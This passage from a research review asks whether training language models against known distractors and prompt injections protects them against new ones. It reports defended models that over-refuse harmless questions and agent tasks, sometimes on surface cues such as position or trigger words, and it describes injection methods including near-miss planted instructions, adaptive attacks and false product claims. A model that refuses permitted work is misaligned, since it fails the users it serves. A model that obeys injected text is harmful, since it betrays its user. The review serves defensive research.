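4. Turn the graph into sentences using templates, and shuffle the irrelevant sentences in with the rest.

In one problem, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The task is to find the number of meat markets, which is 4 × 4 = 16. An irrelevant sentence gives the number of seafood supermarkets as the sum of the other three quantities, which a model could calculate correctly but doesn't need for the answer.

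The program checks every step of a solution against the right path and counts the solution as correct only if all the steps are right. By this standard, GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, solved 26% of five-step problems with one irrelevant fact and 2% of those with fifteen.

Yang and colleagues then trained five copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model from Meta, on 30,000 problems of up to 15 steps. They trained one copy without distractors as a control, three with light, medium and hard distractors respectively, and the last with a mixture. Harder levels have more distractors. A two-step problem has at most two irrelevant facts at the light level and at least five at the hard level. The table shows the percentage of problems each copy solved.

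| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, none in test | Up to 15 steps, some in test | 16–22 steps, none in test | 16–22 steps, some in test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Light | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Hard | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixture | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

Yang and colleagues call the problems of 16 to 22 steps "out of distribution". These problems are longer than any in training, but their distractors are of the same kind, built by the same program from the same templates. In a separate comparison that varied the number of distractors, the copy trained on light distractors solved 67.2% of the shorter problems with light distractors and 60.6% of those with hard ones. Practice with a few irrelevant facts therefore carried over well to problems with many, but this comparison did not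 test a new kind of irrelevant fact.

Training on light distractors seems to give about as much robustness as training on hard ones, although Yang and colleagues conclude that hard ones give the most. On the shorter problems, adding distractors lowered the control's score by 46 points, compared with only 2.5 points for the copy trained on light distractors and about 4 for the copy trained on hard ones. The light copy scored lower overall because it was worse at the arithmetic problems themselves, with or without distractors, and it is unclear why.

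The same is true of the longer problems. The copies trained on light and medium distractors did worse than the control even when the test had no distractors, so their lower scores don't show that the training made them more easily distracted. Distractors lowered every copy's score by less than 4 points on these problems, because most of the failures were due to length.

Yang and colleagues also infer that the difficulty of the distractors matters more than their variety, because the mixture did worse than the hard set. However, the mixture varied only the number of irrelevant facts, so we can infer little from it about the value of training on different kinds of distractor or different wordings. Varying the wording helped a great deal when Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on cues.

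### Documents, old chats and lookalikes

NoisyBench, the benchmark behind *Lost in the Noise*, covers a wider range of irrelevant text. It takes questions from eleven datasets on document search, reasoning, alignment and the use of software tools. Each question appears once on its own and once with each of three distractors:

- a random document
- a random conversation between other people and a chatbot
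- a *hard negative*, which is a passage that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

Lee and colleagues tested seven models. The smallest drop in average score was 7.6%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash with random documents. The largest was 80.6%, for a small DeepSeek model with hard negatives. The second figure is so high in large part because the benchmark uses the harmonic mean, which a single score near zero can pull down, and this model scored 0.8 on one test of tool use. With an ordinary average, its drop would still be severe, at about 45%.

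Models differed in which distractors lowered their scores most. Random conversations lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average by 19.6%, and random documents lowered it by 9.0%. For the large model DeepSeek-R1, random documents lowered the average more than random conversations did, by 25.3% compared with 17.9%. If resistance to irrelevant text were a single skill, we might expect distractors to rank similarly across models.

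Lee and colleagues also report that random text alone can make a model misaligned, but the scores they cite for this were measured with hard negatives. On BBQ, a test of social bias, hard negatives lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 94.0 to 60.5 and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0 to 33.7. With random documents, the two models scored 90.0 and 87.0. Another of their results supports the claim better. On a test for signs of a survival instinct, random conversations lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84.4 to 53.7.

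To train models against such text, Lee and colleagues built a second dataset, NoisyInstruct, whose questions come with a distractor, a useful hint, both, or neither. They compared supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final answer, and reinforcement learning with an added *rationale-aware reward*. The model earned the added reward only if a judge model found that a marked part of its reasoning copied or paraphrased the real hint.

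Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 on NoisyBench with hard negatives before training. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the average to 16.7. Reinforcement learning on final answers raised it to 31.5, and the extra reward raised it to 33.4. The order was the same with random conversations, where the four averages were 34.8, 21.7, 39.2 and 40.8. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model gained less from training with the extra reward, going from 41.6 to 44.4 on hard negatives.

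The drop after supervised fine-tuning is surprising, since the same general approach worked well on GSM-DC. Lee and colleagues attribute it to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which new training damages abilities the model already had. This is plausible, because NoisyInstruct consists mainly of open-ended writing tasks and NoisyBench tests many other skills, whereas training and testing on GSM-DC used one type of problem. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same questions without distractors would have helped confirm this explanation.

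The gains from reinforcement learning need the same control. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, training on final answers raised Qwen3-4B's score by 9 to 13 points, whichever distractor was present. Lee and colleagues also report that training with the extra reward improved performance on clean prompts. At least part of the gain may therefore come from better problem-solving rather than greater resistance to distractors.

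NoisyInstruct contains the same three types of distractor as NoisyBench. The two datasets draw their random documents and conversations from different collections, and Lee and colleagues checked that no examples overlapped, but the same procedure generated the hard negatives in both. The experiment therefore shows transfer to new content but doesn't show transfer to a new type of distractor.

This is a pity, because the rationale-aware reward might transfer. It teaches the model to find the useful passage, a task that stays the same whatever the surrounding text, while most distractor training shows the model what to ignore, which could be anything. The reward requires the developer to know which passage is useful. Anyone with the two datasets could test whether the training transfers by leaving hard negatives out of training and keeping them in the test.

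### Passages that resemble the right one

Irrelevant passages are a routine problem in *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a system searches a collection of documents and puts the results into the model's prompt. Some results will be useless, and the useless ones that look useful tend to do the most harm.

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to measure this. They give a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and tell it to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. The distracting effect of passage p on question q is

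DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p).

A score of 0 means the model is certain to decline, and a score of 1 means it is certain to attempt an answer. One question was when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network, and the correct answer is April 2005. A passage about a later English version, which began in September 2007, scored 1.0 for all seven models in the study. Llama-3.2-3B gave the 2007 date even when the prompt also included the passage with the correct date. A passage like this is close to being a cue because it supplies a wrong answer, although it doesn't present that date as the answer to the question.

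Adding a passage with a score above 0.8 next to the correct one lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model. Passages with a score below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points. Improving the search with a *reranker*, a second model that reorders the results by relevance, did not solve the problem. The irrelevant passages that still reached the top were more distracting than before, presumably because an irrelevant passage that the search system ranks highly is also likely to mislead the model that reads it.

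Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions, each with five passages. One version of the training data used ordinary search results. Another used the most distracting passages available, some from searches and some written by a language model. The model-written passages included hypothetical scenarios, denials of a wrong answer and tentative statements of one. Testing models trained on ordinary search results against the most distracting passages only partly tests transfer to a new category, because some of those passages also came from searches.

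| Training passages | 3B model, ordinary test | 3B model, hard test | 8B model, ordinary test | 8B model, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2 | 30.9 | 48.2 | 31.0 |
| Ordinary search results | 50.4 | 31.3 | 54.9 | 39.1 |
| Most distracting | 46.7 | 39.2 | 51.8 | 47.6 |

The figures are percentages of correct answers on questions from the same dataset as the training questions. For the 3B model, practice with ordinary results added 6.2 points on ordinary results but only 0.4 on hard passages. For the 8B model, it added 6.7 points on ordinary results and 8.1 on hard passages, so the benefit seems to have carried over in full. However, no control model was trained without irrelevant passages, so the larger model may simply have learned the expected style of answer.

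The hard passages also may not have taught the models much about ignoring distractors. The biggest gains came on questions for which none of the five passages contained the answer. Across all the test passages for this dataset, training on hard passages raised the 8B model's accuracy on such questions from 12.8% to 32.0%. When one of the passages did contain the answer, accuracy rose only from 56.7% to 59.8%, compared with 62.4% after training on ordinary results. The models seem to have partly learned to fall back on their own knowledge when the passages look poor, which is useful but is a different skill from finding the right passage among several wrong ones.

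### Training on random documents, testing on other noise

Transfer between kinds of irrelevant document would be useful because training against many separate types takes a lot of computing power, as *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025) points out. The paper describes one earlier classification with three types and another with seven.

Misrahi, Chirkova and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B to answer questions from five retrieved documents. In some versions, they replaced the least relevant of the five with random documents. They then tested three changes to the prompt: replacing four of the five documents with random ones, as in training; skipping the reranker, which lets in more documents that are related but unhelpful;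 and supplying twenty documents instead of five.

The table gives the number of correct answers after each change as a share of the number before it, so 1 means no loss. The last column is the model's ordinary score, on a scale from 0 to 1. "Short answers" are the standard answers in the training data, and "full answers" are longer ones written by a stronger model.

| Training | Random documents | No reranker | Twenty documents | Ordinary score |
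|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Short answers (control) | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Short answers, random documents added | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Full answers (control) | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| Full answers, random documents added | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

With short answers, training on random documents improved resistance to random documents by 0.11, and to the two other changes by 0.02 and 0.03. Dividing the average of the two smaller gains by the larger one gives a transfer ratio of 0.025 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 0.23. The control lost little on the other two changes, so there was little to gain. Measured as a share of the control's losses, the ratio is about 0.7, but this depends on tiny differences between rounded figures. With full answers, the ratio is slightly negative because the trained model was less resistant than its control to twenty documents.

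Two other comparisons in the table make this result less encouraging. The untrained model was already more resistant to random documents (0.96) than the model trained on them with short answers (0.94). Fine-tuning on clean search results had made the model more distractible, and adding random documents to the training data mostly reversed this.

The other problem is that the added documents lowered the ordinary score from 0.65 to 0.61. Multiplying each model's ordinary score by its share of answers kept gives a rough estimate of accuracy under each change. By this estimate, adding random documents to the short-answer training raised accuracy from 54% to 57% when the test also had random documents, but slightly lowered it under the other two changes, from 60% to 58% without the reranker and from 62% to 60% with twenty documents.

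Neither of those changes affects only the irrelevant text, though. Skipping the reranker can remove a document that the model needs, and supplying twenty documents can add one. The untrained Llama-3-8B answered more questions correctly with twenty documents than with five. A cleaner test would keep the necessary document in place and change only the irrelevant ones.

### Is resistance to irrelevant material one skill?

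Transfer is more likely if different kinds of irrelevant material cause errors in the same way, but there is some evidence from images that they don't. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) introduced Distract-Bench, a set of 506 questions about images. An image generator added a true but irrelevant detail to each image, and human experts checked that the right answer had not changed.

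Sun and colleagues compared reasoning models, which had extra training to work through problems at length, with the base models they were built on. When blur, noise and similar damage degraded the 506 images, the reasoning models kept about as much of their accuracy as the base models, averaging 1.3 points more. When irrelevant details were added to clear images, the reasoning models kept 5.0 points less. For example, the base model Qwen2.5-VL kept 92.1% of its accuracy, and the five reasoning models built on it kept between 84.4% and 90.3%.

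All six pairs of models showed this pattern, but five of the pairs share the same base model, so they are not six independent results. Some of the gaps are also small. In the sixth pair, which has a different base model, the base model lost 1.2 points and the reasoning model lost 4.0, a difference of about 14 questions.

None of these models had practised on distractors, so Distract-Bench does not measure whether such practice helps against new ones. It does show that training can weaken resistance to one kind of interference while leaving resistance to another almost unchanged. In its written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 mentioned the added detail for 53.4% of its wrong answers but only 9.1% of its right ones. This suggests that the difference arises because an irrelevant detail gives a model something else to reason about, and a model that reasons at length has more opportunity to use it,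 whereas a blurred image makes the evidence harder to see.

Kinds of irrelevant text can differ in a similar way. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) gave 16 open-weight models a four-step chain of if-then rules mixed with up to 128 irrelevant rules. Only some of the models got worse, and only when there were many irrelevant rules. These rules were about invented names that were not meant to appear in the chain, so a model could discard them by matching names. Matching names would not be enough in GSM-DC, where the irrelevant facts often refer to quantities that the solution uses. The two tests used different models, which could also explain the difference in results. Still, a model that learned in training to discard text with unfamiliar names would cope well with random documents but gain little protection against a misleading fact about a familiar quantity.

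### How new were the distractors?

The table ranks the studies by the highest of the four steps of novelty that each tested after distractor training. No study isolated the effect of a new mechanism from the effects of other changes.

| Study | Distractors in training | What was new in the test | Highest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | None | Not applicable | None |
| Islam and colleagues | None | Not applicable | None |
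| Yang and colleagues | Irrelevant quantities | Longer problems, more distractors | New content |
| Lee and colleagues | Random documents, conversations, hard negatives | Other examples of the same three types | New content |
| Amiraz and colleagues | Ordinary search results | Harder passages, some written by a model | New category, in part |
| Misrahi and colleagues | Random documents | Related but unhelpful documents, longer lists | New category, though useful documents changed too |

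## Does training against known injected instructions stop new ones?

A *prompt injection* is an instruction hidden in material that a model is only meant to read, such as a web page or an email. If a user asks an assistant to read out the latest email, and it contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the assistant should read the instruction out without following it. Training against known injections helps models resist many new ones, and some recent methods transfer well to new tasks. But with several defences, models partly learned to react to surface patterns, and attackers who adapt to a defence succeed more often than fixed tests suggest.

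An injected instruction is harder to ignore than most distractors because it looks like something the model should act on. A surplus fact in an arithmetic problem is irrelevant no matter who supplies it, but "Forward every email to this address" is a command to obey when the user types it and a distractor when it appears inside an email. The model therefore has to keep track of where the text came from.

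A model could do well in training without learning this. If every planted instruction in the training data comes late in the prompt and sounds like an attack, the model could learn to ignore any text that comes late or contains certain words. It could also learn to refuse whenever anything looks odd.

### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed ranking instructions by source. The system message, which sets the model's general rules, ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then the output of tools such as web search. OpenAI later added a rank for application developers between the system message and the user.

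Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give a formal version. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses and Cᵢ the set of responses that instruction i allows, counting down from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that set is not empty, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

Each instruction narrows the choice of responses unless it would leave none, in which case the model ignores it. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request. If the user asks for an answer in Spanish, the model can do so without revealing the PIN.

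This rule applies only when instructions conflict. An instruction on a web page to add a link to the summary does not conflict with the user's request for a summary, so the rule as written would let the model add the link. Wallace and colleagues avoided this problem by treating every instruction in search results or tool output as one to ignore.

They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on both compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible ones, they split a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into parts, placed the parts at different ranks and trained the model to satisfy them all. For many conflicting ones, they used something close to consistency training. They took the model's response to the prompt without the lower-ranking instruction, then trained the model to give that same response when the instruction was included.

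Wallace and colleagues also kept some kinds of attack out of training: jailbreaks, attempts to extract passwords, and injections in the output of tools other than the web browser. They report that robustness to jailbreaks still rose by over 30%. However, the model also refused or ignored more harmless requests, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did after consistency training, so part of this gain may come from refusing or ignoring requests more often rather than from better recognizing who is giving the instruction.

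### Signs that models learn surface patterns

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the defences StruQ and SecAlign on versions of Llama 3 and Mistral. StruQ puts trusted instructions and untrusted data in separate marked fields and fine-tunes the model to follow only the instructions. SecAlign also trains the model on pairs of responses, so that it prefers the one that ignores the planted instruction. The researchers used only harmless prompts, so every refusal was a mistake.

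The researchers put two unrelated questions in one prompt to test the effect of position. The table shows how often each model refused to answer questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Defence | Refused first question | Refused second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | None | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 | StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 | SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral | None | 2.7% | 2.3% |
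| Mistral | StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral | SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

This is strong evidence that the models had learned to reject whatever came later in the prompt. The pattern was the same on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, where Llama 3 with StruQ refused 14% of first questions and 66% of second ones.

The evidence on trigger words is weaker. Li and colleagues gave the models 113 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks, such as "override". Llama 3 refused 7.1% of them without a defence, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign, a difference of 6 to 10 prompts. Mistral refused more with StruQ but none with SecAlign. The paper's headline figure, a rise in false refusals of up to 50%, comes from a separate filter that screens prompts before they reach a model. That filter wrongly flagged 9.1% of ordinary prompts and 58.5% of those with trigger words. It still flagged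 47.7% after the researchers removed the trigger words, so something else about the prompts caused most of the gap. Removing the words lowered another filter's false alarms from 53.9% to 23.8%, so the words did matter for that filter.

The test of unfamiliar topics shows very little. Li and colleagues found that the defended models scored lower on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions, and attributed this to topics missing from the defence training. But they did not compare familiar topics with unfamiliar ones. Five of the six average scores they report also match those from the two-question test, so the models may instead have scored lower because they refused to answer the second question.

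### The cost to agents

A model that refuses too readily does more damage as an *agent*, which carries out a task over many steps with software tools. Li and Zhao (2026) gave defended models 97 tasks in settings such as banking and travel in *The Autonomy Tax*. They looked separately at the first step, when the model has seen only its instructions and the task, and no tool output that could contain an injected instruction.

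| Model | Defence | Failed at first step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.1% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | StruQ | 77.3% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | SecAlign | 47.4% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta SecAlign | 5.2% | 85.6% |
| Mistral 7B | None | 2.1% | 50.5% |
| Mistral 7B | StruQ | 76.3% | 14.4% |
| Mistral 7B | SecAlign | 46.4% | 1.0% |

SecAlign doubled the share of tasks on which Mistral ran out of steps, from 49.5% to 99%. The paper's abstract compares the 99% with 13% for undefended models, but 13% is the figure for Llama 3.

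Li and Zhao argue that early failures start loops that the agent cannot recover from. This fits Mistral better than Llama 3, which failed the first step on 77% of tasks with StruQ and still completed 80% of them. SecAlign models refused to act, which looks like misplaced suspicion, while StruQ models mostly produced malformed commands, which could mean that fine-tuning had made them worse at using tools. A control fine-tuned on the same data without attacks would help distinguish these explanations.

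Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, largely avoided these drawbacks. *LOCALALIGN* (Gong, Wang and Liu, 2026) describes two changes behind this improvement: the developers varied the position of the planted instruction and used the model's own responses as training targets. When the position varies, training no longer rewards the model for discounting text late in the input. Chua and colleagues similarly found that more varied training data greatly improved transfer for misleading cues. The comparison with the undefended model in the table is inexact because Meta SecAlign uses a newer Llama model.

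Li and Zhao also report that defence training made Llama 3 refuse fewer of 289 difficult attacks. It refused 82.7% without a defence, 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign. The defended models also refused more of the 61 harmless technical texts, 70.5% with StruQ and 24.6% with SecAlign, compared with none without a defence. These refusals of harmless texts are clear evidence that the defended models were poor at telling attacks from harmless text. The drop in refused attacks is harder to interpret because the measure counts only refusals as successes. Both defences train a model to ignore a planted instruction and carry on with its task, and a model that did so would be scored as having failed.

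### Training on conflicts between simple rules

IH-Challenge is OpenAI's attempt to train on the hierarchy without teaching such shortcuts. Each training task has a simple high-ranking rule, such as including the word "kiwi", writing valid JSON or keeping a PIN secret. A second model writes lower-ranking messages meant to make the trained model break the rule, and adjusts them as the trained model improves. A short program checks whether the response follows the rule. Some tasks are harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing those counts as a failure.

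Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini, a small 2025 model from OpenAI, by reinforcement learning on these tasks. Its average score across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Some of those tests use the training tasks, and others, such as protecting a password, closely resemble them. The tests in the table are less similar. The last column gives the share of the original failures that training removed, calculated from rounded scores.

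| Test | Failures before | Failures after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System message against user | 16% | 5% | 69% |
| Developer against user | 17% | 5% | 71% |
| System message against developer | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| RealGuardrails, distractors | 12% | 5% | 58% |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten | 18% | 11% | 39% |
| CyberSecEval 2, injections and other conflicts | 12% | 9% | 25% |
| OpenAI's internal injection test | 56% | 0% | 100% |

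The internal injection test is the most impressive result. Its attacks try to make an agent do things like send malicious emails, which is very different from training rules such as leaving out the word "kiwi", so the model seems to have learned something broader than the rules it was trained on. But the gains range from none to complete protection, and the study has no control. Guo and colleagues also mixed in ordinary training on tool use and writing to preserve the model's abilities, and this may account for part of the improvement in agent tasks.

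When the system message contained a safety policy, the model's rate of unsafe responses also fell, from 6.6% to 0.7%, although no training task involved judging whether a request was harmful. The hierarchy plausibly explains this transfer, because a user's harmful request conflicts with the policy in the same way that a request for the PIN conflicts with the secrecy rule.

Measuring only resistance to attacks can favor a worse model that refuses too many harmless requests. Another version of the training left out the harmless requests that look forbidden, and average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%. But the model's score on tests of unnecessary refusal, where higher is better, fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and its helpfulness on sensitive requests fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

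### Training on near misses

In LocalAlign, Gong and colleagues argue instead that standard training uses planted instructions whose results are too easy to reject. In their example, the user asks whether a forecast indicates a sunny or cloudy day and wants "true" or "false", and the correct answer is "true". A typical planted instruction asks for a multiplication, so a model that obeys it answers "98". The model can learn to avoid this by rejecting answers that obviously belong to another task. An attack that aims for "false" can still succeed, because "false" looks like an answer to the user's question.

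LocalAlign therefore generates planted instructions that lead to wrong but plausible answers. In the same example, the planted instruction is to judge whether the forecast suggests rain, and the resulting answer is "false". The method starts with a model already trained with Meta SecAlign and gives more weight to the examples that the model is least able to tell apart.

The direct evidence for the diagnosis is modest. Across 6,133 examples, a defended model was somewhat more likely to produce the attacker's answer when that answer was closer to the correct one. But the correlation between distance and likelihood was only −0.22, so distance explains about 5% of the variation.

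The training results support it better. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B with the most effective of several standard attacks. The fourth column comes from a version of LocalAlign that used ordinary planted instructions instead of near misses.

| Test data | No defence | Meta SecAlign | LocalAlign without near misses | LocalAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
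| AlpacaFarm (source used in training) | 89.4 | 1.4 | – | 0.0 |
| HotpotQA (facts from several documents) | 74.0 | 44.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 |
| Qasper (long documents) | 83.0 | 45.0 | 27.0 | 7.0 |
| InjecAgent (agents with tools) | 81.1 | 13.5 | 21.5 | 0.0 |
| SEP (separating instructions from data) | 91.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 90.4 | 8.2 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
| Open-Prompt (task hijacking) | 87.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
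| Average of the six unseen sources | 84.5 | 18.5 | 14.4 | 2.5 |

With Meta SecAlign, attacks succeed only 1.4% of the time on the familiar source but 18.5% of the time on the others. Without a control, a rough transfer ratio is the drop in attack success on the other sources divided by the drop on the familiar one, which gives (84.5 − 18.5) ÷ (89.4 − 1.4) = 0.75 for Meta SecAlign and (84.5 − 2.5) ÷ (89.4 − 0) ≈ 0.92 for LocalAlign. Most of LocalAlign's advantage comes from the near misses, since the rest of the method lowered the average only from 18.5% to 14.4%.

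These tests mainly introduced new tasks and new attacker goals. Gong and colleagues also tried attacks that an automated search had tuned using the model's internals. Even when adapted to the defence, these succeeded only 0.5% of the time against LocalAlign, compared with 2.4% against Meta SecAlign. LocalAlign had not trained on such attacks, so its resistance transferred to a new kind of attack, but the main results cover only the familiar source.

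The defended models also scored lower on some tests of general ability, though Gong and colleagues describe their abilities as comparable to those of the undefended models. Llama's score on a test of following instructions fell from 80.3% to 73.9%, and Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro fell from 56.7% to 49.4%. Most of each drop had already occurred with Meta SecAlign.

### Competing instructions as distractors

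*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (Shbita, Hind and colleagues, 2026) changed the format of the prompt as well as the training. In LLMON, developed at IBM, every instruction and piece of data has its own label. A separate block names the one instruction to carry out and the data to use. The model should treat everything else as text, even if it sounds like a command.

The training data included 133,000 examples with one to three competing instructions and up to three irrelevant pieces of data. These distractors did not change the correct response. For example, a prompt might contain instructions to summarise, translate and count words, with only the word count selected. The competing instructions are ordinary tasks, so training on them could teach a model to use the labels without teaching it what attacks look like.

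The researchers trained two of IBM's Granite models and compared them with versions trained on conventional prompts. The success rate of injections in the output of an agent's tools fell from 99.2% to 5.6% for the smaller model and from 52.8% to 3.1% for the larger one. IBM's security team then ran its own attacks. The smaller model resisted 90.3% of indirect attacks similar to those in training and 79.0% of dissimilar ones. The larger model resisted 83.6% and 75.9%, respectively. The conventional models resisted under 3% overall, so the transfer ratio is close to 0.9 for both sizes.

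The results don't show how much the competing instructions contributed, because the training also included 130,000 examples with planted attacks, and a final stage used about 1,000 more pairs of responses to injections. Shbita and colleagues did not test a version without these examples, or one with the new format alone. Leaving out the planted attacks would show whether training on harmless distractors is enough to protect against malicious ones.

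The protection was much weaker when the attack came from the user. The two models resisted only 33% to 37% of these direct attacks, although this was still at least twice as many as the conventional versions did. The format helps little here because the user's message is the instruction the model is supposed to carry out.

### Whole tasks as distractors

An injected instruction can also come with its own task. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, embedded competition maths problems, coding problems, logic puzzles, bracket-matching exercises and simple arithmetic in unrelated prompts. They added an instruction that conflicted with the main task, such as always choosing option E. On a knowledge test, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, fell from 89.2% to under 1% with each kind of distractor.

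The embedded puzzles may not have caused most of the drop in accuracy. Injected instructions without a puzzle also lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to below 1%. They lowered Qwen3-8B's from 84.0% to 1.6%, while the versions with puzzles left it anywhere from under 1% to 12.8%.

To build a defence, the researchers fine-tuned four small models on about 5,100 good responses to prompts with distractors, then on 1,500 pairs of good and bad responses. They report that Qwen3-8B's accuracy under attack rose from 4.5% to 57.8% on the knowledge test and from 5.8% to 57.3% when it had to judge other models' answers. Its accuracy on clean prompts barely changed, so the gain reflects greater resistance to the attack.

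This result shows transfer to new content, but not to new kinds of distractor. The test used different main tasks from training, but the researchers drew the training distractors from all five attack categories and tested the trained models on three of them: maths, coding and logic.

Even this transfer was uneven. Qwen3-8B was the only one of the four models to gain more than 50 points on any test, and it gained only 9.7 on a test of following instructions. A Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs gained 8.8 points on the knowledge test and lost 2.1 when used as a judge.

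### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

Most of these results come from fixed lists of attacks, which tend to overstate the protection because a real attacker can see what fails and try something else. With Meta SecAlign, standard attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded on 11.6% of MMLU questions, but attacks adapted to this type of defence succeeded on 89.4%. With LocalAlign, the adapted attacks succeeded on only 9.1%. LocalAlign's weakest result was on HotpotQA with Llama, where the attack success rate rose from 8% to 23%.

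Guo and colleagues paid 127 people to attack GPT-5-Mini on the IH-Challenge tasks. The attackers earned bonuses for success and could revise their attempts. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks before the training and 11.7% after it, even though they made more attempts per task against the trained model. This is a large improvement, but the model had been trained on these kinds of task. The researchers also trained another model to attack it, and that model's success rate rose steadily during its training.

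*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of defences on a common platform and found the same weaknesses. Defences that worked on some tasks often failed on others, and an attack that adapted to feedback got past many of them. The paper also identifies a case that ranking instructions cannot solve. If a user asks which product to buy, an attacker may be able to change the answer by putting a false statement in a product description, without planting any instruction. The model needs the description to answer the question, so it cannot discard the statement because of its source. It has to judge whether the statement is true, and learning to ignore injected instructions gives it little practice at that.

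## Do image classifiers trained on known distortions withstand new ones?

Image classifiers, which name the object in a picture, usually withstand a new distortion only if it resembles one they trained on. Training on a very different distortion tends to help little and sometimes does harm. Research on these classifiers provides the oldest and most systematic evidence on whether resistance transfers. The original experiments, from 2018 to 2021, mostly used networks that are small by current standards, and work from 2025 on larger models has changed some of their conclusions.

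Blur, noise and snow are distractors because they change a photo without changing what it shows. Transfer is easier to test with these distortions than with text, because researchers can generate them by formula and set their strength exactly. Researchers can also train a network from scratch on pictures they control, so that a held-out distortion is new to the network. This is rarely possible with language models, because their pretraining may already have included the held-out distractor.

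### Better than people, but only at one distortion

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with networks on twelve distortions, including blur, low contrast, rotation and random noise. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or car. Three standard networks trained on ordinary photos did about as well as people on simple colour changes and worse on everything else. As the pictures got harder to see, the networks also gave the same few answers more often, and one labelled almost every very noisy picture a bottle.

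The researchers then trained new networks from scratch on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion by a large margin, but it did not generally do better on others. The clearest failure involved uniform noise, which adds a random amount to the brightness of every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people, yet a network trained on either one scored close to chance on the other.

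Training on more distortions did not solve the problem. Two networks practised on eight distortions each. One never saw uniform noise and the other never saw salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on all eight, but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Practice on the other distortions therefore closed at most about an eighth of the gap between guessing and direct training:

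(14 − 6.25) ÷ (70 − 6.25) ≈ 0.12.

The uniform-noise images were also greyscale, with contrast cut to 30%, so they combined changes that the first network's training had included only separately. This may have made them harder to classify, but it cannot explain the result for salt-and-pepper noise, because the second network had been trained on those combined changes.

Some networks trained on uniform noise plus one other distortion improved on a few distortions they had not seen. But these networks trained for twice as long as networks trained on a single distortion, and a network trained on uniform noise alone also improved when it trained for longer. Geirhos and colleagues suspect that the extra training explains most of the gain.

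People had no practice with many of these distortions either, so the human results show that broad resistance is at least possible.

### Measuring similarity between distortions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, argue that a network will handle a new distortion mainly when it is close to something in its training. They first tested networks on motion blur, which none had seen. Training on shifted or otherwise moved pictures helped a lot, while training on changed colours did not help. The training procedure sometimes overlaid several altered copies of a picture, and overlaid copies that are slightly shifted look like blur. A distortion that is not on the training list can therefore still resemble what the network saw in training.

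They measured the distance between training and test distortions in four steps.

1. Take a network trained on ordinary pictures and read the values in its last hidden layer, which serve as a numerical summary of each picture.
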